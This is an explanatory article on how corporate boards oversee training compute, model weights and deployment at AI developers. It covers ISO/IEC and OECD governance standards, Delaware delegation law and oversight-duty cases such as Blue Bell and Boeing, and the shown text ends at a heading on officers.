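# Board oversight of training compute, model weights and deployment at AI developers

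## What a board does, and the three decisions it oversees

A board of directors governs a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive to run the business. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the board is legally responsible for decisions that have consequences far beyond the company: how much computing power to use to train a model, how to protect the finished model or whether to give it away, and when to let people use it. Executives make most of these decisions. Board oversight is the directors' part in them, from setting rules beforehand to intervening afterwards.

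The rules of board oversight come from company law, international standards and governance codes. They predate modern AI, and their drafters mostly had ordinary businesses in mind, so applying them to an AI developer takes some interpretation.

### The board and management

Management consists of the chief executive and the officers and staff who act under the board's authority. The chief executive often has a seat on the board as well. Germany and some other countries separate the supervisory board from the management board. American companies have a single board of executives and outside directors, and most outside directors have other work.

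Such a board cannot run the company. If it meets for one day six times a year, the directors have six days to deal with the accounts, executive pay, lawsuits, acquisitions and strategy. In that same year, researchers may start thousands of training jobs, most of them small experiments, and engineers will change who has access to which system almost daily. Directors therefore delegate, which means they give a committee, an officer or another body authority to decide, while the board stays accountable and can take the authority back. A decision that law, charter or board policy leaves to the board alone is a reserved matter. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, limits delegation by prohibiting abdication, in which directors give authority away so completely that they can no longer use their own judgment.

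### Evaluate, direct, monitor

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint standard, ISO/IEC 38500, on how boards should govern information technology. Its current third edition, *Governance of IT for the organization* (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes the board's work as evaluating, directing and monitoring. The board evaluates by making informed judgements about the organisation's present and future circumstances and opportunities. It directs by setting objectives, strategies and policies that communicate "desired purposes and outcomes". It monitors by reviewing routine progress reports, periodically checking results against strategy, and checking compliance with the law and the organisation's own policies, "as a basis for appropriate decisions and adjustments".

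At an AI developer, directors evaluate when they weigh a plan for a new data centre or question the test results of a new model. They direct when they adopt a policy that no model with a specified dangerous ability may go on sale without a specified safeguard. They monitor when they compare what staff did with what the policy required. Monitoring in this sense also requires the power to change things afterwards, so directors who can only read reports are not monitoring.

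The 2024 edition added a further task, engaging stakeholders. It also notes that management can set objectives, strategies and policies if the governing body has delegated that authority. A board may thus delegate much of the directing, but ISO/IEC leave ultimate accountability for the whole organisation with the governing body.

*Governance of organizations* (ISO, 2021), a companion standard, defines responsibility as an obligation to act and take decisions, and delegation as the assignment of authority and responsibility to someone else. Accountability is an obligation to another party for the fulfilment of a responsibility. It includes a duty to inform and explain, and others can enforce consequences for failure. A board that lets the chief executive decide when to release a model has therefore delegated authority and responsibility for that decision, but it remains accountable for the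 result. Directors cannot explain a decision they know nothing about, so they need reports back whenever they delegate.

ISO/IEC (2022) applied the model to AI in standard 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations*, which states the principle that the governing body's accountability "cannot be delegated". As of June 2026, ISO's list of the responsible committee's work shows the 2022 edition as current, with no revision under way, although it still refers to the 2015 edition of 38500. Despite its title, the standard covers AI developers as well as their customers, because ISO/IEC define "use of AI" as developing or applying an AI system through any part of its life cycle.

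Under ISO/IEC 38507, the board approves strategy, learns about AI in general terms and decides how AI fits the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. Management chooses the specific systems within that guidance. The organisation should be willing to modify or abort projects as risks change. The standard also includes a diagram of a system's life cycle, from inception to retirement, to help boards find the "gates" where they need to address a governance question. Suggested remedies for boards that cannot keep up include more AI skill among the directors, more frequent reviews, and subcommittees for risk, audit or ethics. Directors may not shift responsibility onto the AI system, and they can face penalties, removal or legal action where poor diligence or oversight allowed harm.

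This guidance is voluntary and written for organisations of any kind and size, and it fits an AI developer imperfectly. A bank that wants a credit-scoring system can sensibly leave the choice of system to management. For an AI developer, the system is the product and the main source of risk, so the decision to train it looks more like strategy, which the board approves. The guidance separates strategy from the choice of tools, but that distinction does not settle where a large training run belongs. No clause heading in 38507 covers training compute or the security of a trained model either. A developer's board therefore has to decide for itself which of these matters need its approval and which to leave to management.

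### The OECD's list of board functions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, maintains a more general code, the *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance*. OECD ministers adopted the current text in June 2023, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed it that September. The code is mainly for listed companies. It has no legal force of its own, but governments draw on it for their national codes.

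The OECD's Principles of Corporate Governance list nine key functions of a board. One is to review and guide corporate strategy, major plans of action and annual budgets, and to oversee major capital expenditures, acquisitions and divestitures. For an AI developer, that includes data centres and long contracts for chips. Overseeing capital spending falls short of approving it, so a board could follow the Principles and still let executives sign individual contracts within a budget.

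Another function is to review risk management policies. The OECD expects the board to specify the types and degree of risk that the company will accept, and how the company will manage "the risks it creates through its operations and relationships". That wording covers harm to outsiders as well as losses to the company. The commentary also specifically mentions digital security, including the handling of cloud services, which is directly relevant to protecting a trained model. A committee may do much of the detailed work, but the full board should keep final responsibility for overseeing the risk management system.

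The board also selects the chief executive and can replace them. This is the strongest power most boards have, but replacing a chief executive is a drastic way to stop a single launch.

Almost everything else a board does depends on information, and management controls most of it. The OECD therefore recommends channels besides the chief executive, such as internal auditors who report to an independent audit committee and a confidential way for employees to report unethical or illegal conduct. It also recommends protecting directors from lawsuits over decisions that turn out badly, provided they were diligent, informed and free of conflicts of interest. Delaware law also imposes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings.

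### Compute, weights and deployment

Training compute is the computation used to train a model, and the hardware and money needed to supply it. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. A board can oversee training compute at three points. First, the company commits money, usually through purchases or multi-year contracts. It then divides the capacity among uses such as training the next model, serving customers and doing safety research. Finally, someone starts a training run, monitors it, and either stops it or lets it finish.

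In an invented but plausible example, a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for five years, a commitment of about $8.8 billion. A 90-day training run on all of them accounts for about $430 million of that, or 5 per cent. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40 per cent of that rate, the run uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Stopping it halfway would save almost no cash, because the rent continues, although it would free the chips for other work. The board therefore has the most control over spending when the company signs the contract, but it controls what the company creates by overseeing the run. Directors who approve only the contract may have no say in what the company trains on those chips.

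Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Guarding weights means limiting who can reach them and making theft hard. This work is continuous, so no particular date prompts a board to review it. Sharing weights means giving a copy to a chosen party, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model or a government body that tests it. Publishing them means letting anyone download the file.

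Deployment means putting a model to use. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without release, perhaps to write code or run experiments. This can begin when an engineer gives a few colleagues access, with no launch announcement to prompt the board to discuss it. External deployment gives people outside the developer access, often in stages that begin with a small group of testers. If the developer runs the model on computers it controls, it can restrict or withdraw the model later. Publishing the weights is also external deployment, but it means giving up that control.

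| Decision | Cost to the company | Speed | Reversibility | Who bears the harm of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing money for compute | Up to billions of dollars | Months of negotiation | Possible at a price, by cancelling or reselling | Shareholders and lenders first |
| Allocating capacity | Work forgone elsewhere | Days or weeks | High for future use; lost time is gone | Customers or research teams; the public if safety work goes short |
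| Starting or stopping a run | Chip time and delay | Weeks to plan a start; perhaps minutes to stop | A stopped run can resume from a saved copy | The company; outsiders if the model affects systems beyond the run |
| Guarding weights | Security spending and slower research | Continuous | None once a thief has a copy | Anyone against whom a thief uses the model |
| Sharing weights | Small | Days or weeks | Partial: deletion is hard to verify | The company, and outsiders if the recipient leaks or misuses them |
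| Publishing weights | Small, apart from lost sales | Minutes, once ready | None in practice | Mostly people outside the company |
| Internal deployment | Small | Immediate | Access can end; the model's changes to code or systems may remain | The company first, then outsiders |
| External deployment | Running costs, with revenue at stake | Days or weeks, often under competitive pressure | Access can end; past harm remains | Users and third parties |

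Companies commonly set the limits of delegated authority in money: a manager may approve one sum, the chief executive a larger one, and anything above that goes to the board. This works tolerably well for compute contracts. For weights and deployment, cost is a poor guide to importance, because an irreversible decision, such as releasing a model's weights, may be among the cheapest and may harm people who have no vote in electing directors. A board that reserved decisions for itself only by price would review the data centre but might not review the release of the model trained there.

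Board oversight need not require a meeting before every release or training run. Directors may understand the technical evidence less well than the staff who produced it, and a dangerous run may need to be stopped within minutes. One reasonable arrangement is to let many people stop a run but few restart it, because an unnecessary stop delays the work, while a dangerous run that continues may do irreversible harm.

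### Frontier safety frameworks and public benefit corporations

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and names who decides. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The developer picks an ability that worries it, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets the level at which stronger precautions become necessary. Staff then test the model for that ability. If the model reaches that level, or if staff cannot rule out that it has, the framework may call for tighter security around the weights, restrictions on deployment or a halt to further training. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In the terms of ISO/IEC 38500, such a document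 is an act of direction by whoever can adopt and amend it. If executives can rewrite it alone, the board has delegated the policy as well as the decisions made under it. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require the largest developers to publish one.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company through which OpenAI runs its business. Delaware's statute also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The directors of a PBC can therefore turn down a profitable release because it would endanger the public, without having to show that caution will pay in the long run. But the statute does little to compel them to do so. A director meets the balancing duty by making an informed,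 disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce this duty; in a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can.

### Questions for each case

Establishing a board's part in any of these decisions means finding out who decided, what reached the board and when, what the board had delegated, and what it could still reverse. The person who decided is the one whose refusal would have stopped the action, and this may be someone well below the chief executive. Directors can evaluate a launch if they are briefed before it, but can only monitor it if they are briefed a week later. Delegation should be recorded in a resolution, a committee charter or a safety framework. If it isn't, executives may have assumed an authority that nobody gave them. What the board can reverse changes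 with time. Directors can forbid the publication of a model's weights beforehand, but afterward they can only replace the executive who published them.

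## What a board may delegate under Delaware law

### Why Delaware matters

American courts settle questions about a company's internal affairs, such as what its directors may delegate, under the law of the state that chartered it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, but Delaware law governs their boards. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, according to the Delaware Attorney General (2025). Its later restructuring moved the business into a new Delaware public benefit corporation and kept the nonprofit as the OpenAI Foundation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Anthropic's certificates of incorporation also come from Delaware, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, dates the earliest to 2021.

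Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were Delaware corporations as of 2025. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. Delaware's rules do not bind the boards of Microsoft, SpaceX, Mistral or DeepSeek, although courts in other American states often consult Delaware decisions.

### Section 141

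Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Exceptions must come from the statute itself or the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state.

The words "under the direction of" in section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allow directors to leave the running of the company to others. Under section 142, officers get their duties from a board resolution or from the bylaws, the company's internal rules. Section 122(5) makes any delegation of authority to an officer or agent subject to section 141(a). A chief executive's power to release models therefore comes from the board, and the board can delegate only part of its power.

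A charter can change that limit. Founders may use it to restrict the board or give some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the duties that go with them. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes a provision of this general type in OpenAI's charter, "consistent with Section 141(a)". The directors of OpenAI's PBC still make decisions on safety and security issues, but they must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

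Section 141(c) lets the board of a company formed since July 1996 create a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all of the board's powers. The committee may not adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. It also may not approve, or recommend to stockholders, anything that the statute requires stockholders to approve, apart from electing or removing directors. This second restriction covers most mergers, amendments to the charter, the sale of substantially all the company's assets and its dissolution.

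The statute thus reserves few matters to the full board, and training runs, transfers of model weights and releases are not among them. A sale of all the company's assets would need the full board because of its size, whether or not the main asset was a set of weights. A board could lawfully let a committee of one or two directors decide every release. Only directors can sit on such a committee. A safety group of executives and researchers may do similar work, but it holds authority delegated to staff and cannot act as the board.

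Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outsiders if they reasonably believe that the subject is within the person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care. A director with no training in biology can therefore vote to release a model on the strength of a report by the company's biosecurity team. The section does not protect a director who knows that the team skipped the main test, or one who received no report to rely on.

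### Delegation and abdication: *Grimes v. Donald*

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) concerned DSC Communications, a Texas telecommunications equipment maker. Under a 1990 contract, its chief executive, James Donald, was responsible for general management and reported to the board. If he judged in good faith that the board had interfered unreasonably with his work, he could give notice of the interference. If the board did not correct the problem, he could leave and collect the benefits due on dismissal without cause.

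Those benefits could reach $20 million. A stockholder, C.L. Grimes, argued that the directors had abdicated, because any serious attempt to supervise Donald might trigger the payment. He demanded that they cancel the terms, and they refused.

The case reached the Supreme Court from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes. *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a later Chancery opinion, recounts the reasoning of both courts. Chancellor William Allen held that a board may not abdicate "either formally or effectively". A contract term that took a decision away from the directors would be formal abdication, and Donald's contract had none. A term that left them the legal power to decide but made using it ruinous would be effective abdication. Allen accepted that a large enough payment might do this, but Grimes had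 not alleged facts showing that DSC could not afford $20 million. Allen still called the interference clause "ill-conceived". In his view, the elected board must set goals, approve plans and monitor progress, which is close to the evaluating, directing and monitoring in ISO/IEC 38500.

The Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal. It reasoned that almost any business decision limits a board's later choices, and that this alone is not abdication. A board that has decided to make bricks, for example, has less freedom to decide to make bottles. By the same reasoning, directors who commit their company to renting chips for five years have used their judgment, even if the contract leaves their successors with little money for anything else.

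A more recent case shows when a payment may be too large. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), the chief executive's contract entitled him to as much as $1 billion if a third of the board (two directors) changed. The Court of Chancery allowed a challenge to the payment to proceed because the threat of having to make it could plausibly have stopped the board from nominating new directors during a contested election.

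### A stockholder's approval rights: the *Moelis* litigation

Investors may also want control over what a board does. Ken Moelis, the founder, chief executive and chairman of the investment bank Moelis & Company, took the bank public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written approval before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers, signing material contracts and changing the company's name. It also entitled him to choose a majority of the directors and to have a proportionate number of his choices on every committee. The agreement was still in force at the time of the ruling in February 2024, although by then he owned about 6.5 per cent of the equity and held 40.4 per cent of the votes.

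A pension fund that owned shares sued. The company replied that every contract limits what a board can do, so a court that struck down this one would have no principled way to uphold a supply contract or a loan. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed. He reviewed decades of cases and found that the successful challenges had all involved a company's internal governance, while courts had upheld ordinary commercial contracts. The agreement with Moelis was plainly about governance. The other parties were the founder and entities he controlled, and most of its terms bound the board. It supported no underlying commercial deal, and the board had no right to end it.

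Laster then applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), under which directors may not lose "in a very substantial way their duty to use their own best judgment". The eighteen approval rights together failed this test because the directors could do almost nothing important without Moelis's prior consent, so "the Board is not really a board". Recasting the rights as vetoes would not have changed the result, because someone who can block nearly every decision controls what the board decides. Laster did not rule on whether any single approval right would have been lawful alone. He also struck down the clause on committees and some of the clauses on board seats, but he let Moelis keep naming board candidates.

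Moelis could have got most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter, since section 141(a) allows a charter to limit the board's authority. Laster suggested issuing a single share of preferred stock with special voting rights. An investor or founder who wanted a lasting veto over an AI developer's releases could use the same approach.

Delaware's legislature soon allowed many such arrangements without a charter provision. Under the new section 122(18), a corporation may contract with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It may promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of named people or bodies. The board must set a minimum consideration (something of value the company receives in return), and a court will not enforce a term that would be unlawful in a charter. The section took effect on August 1, 2024, as Mondaq reports,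 and did not affect the pending *Moelis* appeal.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment on January 20, 2026, because the fund had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that laches, a defence against unreasonably late claims, barred the suit. The fund had sued in March 2023, almost nine years after the agreement. Laches can bar a challenge to a voidable term, which stands until someone successfully challenges it in time, but not to a void term, which never has any effect. The justices held that these terms were at most voidable, because the company could have achieved the same result through its charter. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether the terms were valid under section 141(a).

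The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore neither adopted nor rejected Laster's carefully argued reading of section 141(a). Section 122(18) has removed most of that reading's practical force for contracts with stockholders. That may make safety agreements, as well as founders' vetoes, easier to enforce. For example, if a developer promised a stockholder by contract not to release any model above a stated capability level without that stockholder's consent, the promise would be less vulnerable to legal challenge now than in early 2024.

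Companies can also write exceptions into these agreements. In June 2026, Laster (2026) approved a settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* under which the founders of an insurance business kept narrower approval rights. The board may now act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its duties to the company and its stockholders require it. An AI developer could adopt similar wording so that an investor's consent right would not prevent the directors from withdrawing a dangerous model.

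Section 122(18) covers stockholders acting as stockholders. It does not loosen the rules for delegating to officers, which remain subject to section 141(a) under section 122(5). A founder who is both chief executive and a large stockholder might therefore secure control over releases by contract, even where the board could not irrevocably grant that control to a chief executive who is not a large stockholder.

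### A resolution on model releases

Suppose the board of a Delaware developer wants its chief executive to handle routine launches. Its safety framework defines Level 3 as the point at which a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The board resolves as follows:

- a. The chief executive may approve the release of any model that tests place below Level 3.
- b. Only the board may change the definition of Level 3 or the required tests.
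- c. If the results are inconclusive, the board decides.
- d. The chief executive must send the directors the results, and any written objections from staff, five days before a release.
- e. The board may amend or revoke this authority at any time, and may delay or withdraw any release.

This delegation is very probably lawful, mainly because of clause (e). In *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), one of the cases Laster reviewed, a board had hired a firm to manage the company's investments. The court rejected a claim of improper delegation because the directors could fire the firm at any time.

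The ceiling in clause (a) would not be enough by itself. In *Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land* (1969), directors let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, provided the price exceeded a minimum. The court held the delegation invalid because the officers might judge the company's best interest differently from the board. A stockholder could challenge the delegation of model releases on the same ground, but the better view is that the two cases differ. Selling the whole company is among the few decisions the statute assigns to the board, whereas launching products is ordinary business that officers conduct under the board's direction. No Delaware court is known to have ruled on a resolution like this one, so this conclusion rests on analogy.

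Clauses (b), (c) and (d) are prudent but not strictly necessary. Without clause (b), the chief executive could raise the ceiling by redefining Level 3, and the directors would no longer know what they had delegated. That might still be lawful as long as the board could take the authority back. In *Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright* (1998), a federal appeals court applying Delaware law allowed a board to give an officer power to amend a retirement plan. Clause (d) gives the directors the information and time they need to revoke the authority under clause (e). They can meet by telephone, and unless the bylaws or charter set other numbers, five of nine directors make a quorum and three of those five can revoke the authority. They can also act in writing without meeting if every director consents.

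A few changes would make the resolution an abdication, or close to one. The clearest would be to replace clause (e) with a promise not to revoke the authority for three years without the chief executive's agreement. The directors would then be unable to stop a release they believed was wrong.

Another arrangement would let the board block a release only if an outside laboratory certified the model as dangerous. The directors in the *Bally's Grand* litigation (1997) had given a management company control of a casino and could not end the contract without a lawyer's opinion that their duties required it. The court let a challenge to the contract proceed because the lawyer, not the board, would decide whether those duties required ending it. The casino's board had also promised not to withhold its approval of the budget unreasonably. The same promise about Level 3 models would weaken the board's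 right to refuse, since the chief executive could dispute each refusal as unreasonable. Outside testers can advise the board as long as the directors remain free to disagree.

Finally, even with clause (e) in place, the directors might never dare to use it if the chief executive could resign and collect $1 billion whenever the board stopped a launch. *Grimes* and *Politan* suggest that a court would compare the payment with the company's means and ask whether it actually deterred the board.

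Even the lawful version works badly for published weights, because no board can recall them. The legal test depends mainly on whether directors can take back the power, and little on whether they can undo what an officer has done with it. A careful board would exclude publication from clause (a) and decide those cases itself.

### The business judgment rule

Suppose a model's results are inconclusive and the decision comes to the board under clause (c). The directors read the test report, question the researchers who object to a release, consider a delay of three months and vote to release the model with extra safeguards. Six months later, criminals get past the safeguards and cause serious harm. The share price collapses and stockholders sue the directors.

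Directors sued over a business decision would probably win. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors made the decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, describes the rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A challenger has to rebut the presumption, usually by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering information. If the challenger fails, the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose, even if a wiser board would have chosen differently.

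The main reason for the rule is that stockholders want directors to take some risks. If a release had a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, the company would gain $1.7 billion on average, so its stockholders would want to go ahead. Directors who received none of the gain but might personally have to pay for the loss would refuse. Judges are also poorly placed to reconstruct, after a disaster, how likely it looked beforehand.

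This reasoning is weaker for dangerous models. Stockholders choose to bear a company's risks and can spread their money among many firms. People injured by a misused model made no such choice, and the calculation above leaves out their losses. The rule still protects the directors, because it governs claims about their duties to the company and its stockholders. Injured outsiders must sue the company under other law or rely on regulators.

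The same deference protects a board that acts against its chief executive. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the directors suspended and later dismissed a chief executive who proved at trial that he was a good operator. The court upheld both decisions because the directors had acted in good faith, and running the business well was only part of his job. Directors who remove a chief executive for concealing test results could rely on the same principle, even if the company's products were selling well.

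The business judgment rule does not protect every decision. Directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even for profit, so courts give no deference to a decision to release a model that a statute forbids. A director with a large personal stake in the outcome is not disinterested, although section 144 offers some protection if informed, disinterested directors approve the transaction. Directors can also lose the rule's protection by acting in haste. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a short oral presentation by the chief executive. A board that approved a risky model on similar evidence would be open to the same criticism. Its members might still owe no damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying them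 for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

The rule also requires a decision. A court will respect the board's choice if directors consider the matter and leave releases to the chief executive, but directors who never discuss releases have made no decision. They would face a *Caremark* claim, for breach of the duty of oversight. *AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, applies that duty to companies where AI is a mission-critical risk.

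## The duty to monitor: the Blue Bell and Boeing cases

### From *Caremark* to *Stone v. Ritter*

*Caremark* claims take their name from Caremark International, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice what employees were doing. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them timely information, including on whether the company is obeying the law.

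The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways directors can breach the duty of oversight. They can completely fail to set up any system of reports or controls, or they can have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Both branches require bad faith. A director acts in bad faith by knowingly neglecting a duty, so even serious carelessness is not enough. Bad faith is a form of disloyalty, so a charter provision that protects directors from damages does not cover it.

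The directors in *Stone* won, although their bank had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with a federal law against money laundering. The board had approved policies, assigned staff to file the required reports and received periodic updates, so the directors had a compliance system and had used it, even though it failed.

Most *Caremark* claims fail for similar reasons. A court dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors over defects that had killed customers. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have been a better one.

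Procedure also favours directors. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) only if they show that a majority of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses or demand evidence from the other side. Their main tool for finding those facts is section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets stockholders inspect certain company records, so board minutes are unusually important.

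### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, spread from its plants into its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill and three died. The company recalled everything it had sold, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It ran short of cash and took an investment that diluted its stockholders, one of whom sued.

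*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, compares what managers knew with what the minutes recorded. Like the *Boeing* opinion below, it takes the complaint's allegations as true because there had been no trial. Inspectors had found dripping condensation and other sanitation failures since 2009. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive results on two days in January 2014, but the minutes of the board's January 29 meeting mention neither report. The April minutes record that directors discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September an executive told the board that a sanitation audit had gone well. The directors did not discuss listeria until February 25, 2015, two days after the first recall, and they left the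 response to management.

Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, set aside no regular meeting time for it, and had no protocol requiring managers to send it safety reports. Management, however, had a sanitation manual and written procedures for complaints, and it hired outside testers. Government inspectors also visited the plants regularly. The Court of Chancery thought this was enough and dismissed the *Caremark* claim, because the stockholder seemed to be complaining that the controls worked badly, as in the case against General Motors.

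Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, reversed. Food regulations mostly govern how managers run plants, so complying with them shows little about what the directors learn. Executives had also discussed operations with the board, but executives at any company do that. If those discussions were enough, Strine wrote, "*Caremark* would be a chimera." The board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

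The ruling requires little of directors. They must try to set up a monitoring system, but they may design it themselves, and courts will not judge afterwards how well it worked. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) that delegating compliance entirely to management may itself breach the duty of oversight. A board can therefore delegate lawfully under section 141 and still breach that duty by asking for no reports.

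Strine also revived the claims against the chief executive and another manager. Whether those claims could proceed depended on the independence of one director, who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his career to the chief executive's family. The Court of Chancery had counted him as independent because he once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. Strine thought that suing a friend was much harder. The same reasoning could matter at an AI developer whose directors are old friends or former colleagues of its founders.

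The Supreme Court sent the case back for further proceedings, and the parties settled in 2020 for a reported $60 million without a trial.

### Boeing

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases new software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor prone to false readings, and Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about it. Regulators grounded the fleet for twenty months. In 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

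*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) traces the board's role to August 2011, when the directors approved development of the aircraft. Three people present recalled that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive full authority over the final specifications and production, without further board approval. Directors who approved a budget for a new AI model and left every later decision to the chief executive would be delegating in much the same way.

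Boeing's board had five standing committees. The audit committee handled risk, but its charter did not mention aircraft safety. From the start of the 737 MAX programme until the grounding, the committee's discussions of the aircraft concerned money and production. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but this was a group of middle managers with no reporting line to the directors. In 2015 engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single failed sensor, but their question did not reach the board. Neither did an internal analysis, which found that the software could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond but assumed that pilots would need only four.

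The records after the first crash are worse for the directors. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week to email them, and his message did not mention MCAS. Their first call about the crash was optional and produced no minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and another five for eight business items, including the effect of supply problems on deliveries. In February, about two weeks before the second crash, they formally decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs.

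The directors argued that they had followed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) long certification of the aircraft. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn rejected this for the same reason Strine had given in *Marchand*. Certification showed that management had sought a regulator's approval, and the board had followed its progress mainly to judge delivery dates and revenue. The approval was also unreliable, because Boeing's pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Muilenburg's updates did not count as a reporting system either. He sent them when he chose to, and in them he blamed Lion Air's crew and repair shop and insisted the aircraft was safe.

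Bad faith is usually the hardest element to show, but here the evidence came from the directors' own statements. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and safety. He recalled that every board meeting had opened with safety at Medtronic, a medical-device company where he and Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, had both served on the board. The directors also publicly claimed credit for oversight they had not carried out. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft, but it had done neither. Zurn inferred that Calhoun, at least, had known what the board should have been doing.

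Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed under both branches because the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored the Lion Air crash, a red flag that directors could learn about from a newspaper. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the plaintiffs had not shown why the board could not decide whether to sue the officers. She also dismissed a challenge to the board's decision to let Muilenburg retire with about $38.6 million in unvested stock, since avoiding a public fight was a plausible business reason.

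The case settled for $237.5 million, the Associated Press reported in *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing itself, so none of it went to the victims' families. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes the other terms in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise. Its chief safety and compliance officers must now report to a board committee on aerospace safety. The lack of such reporting had left the directors uninformed.

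The plaintiffs had obtained more than 44,100 documents under section 220 before suing. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that if Boeing had produced no record of a safety discussion, none had taken place. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed section 220 so that it mainly covers formal materials such as minutes and papers given to the board. Stockholders today would find it harder to get emails like Collins's, so the minutes matter even more.

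### Officers: the McDonald's decision

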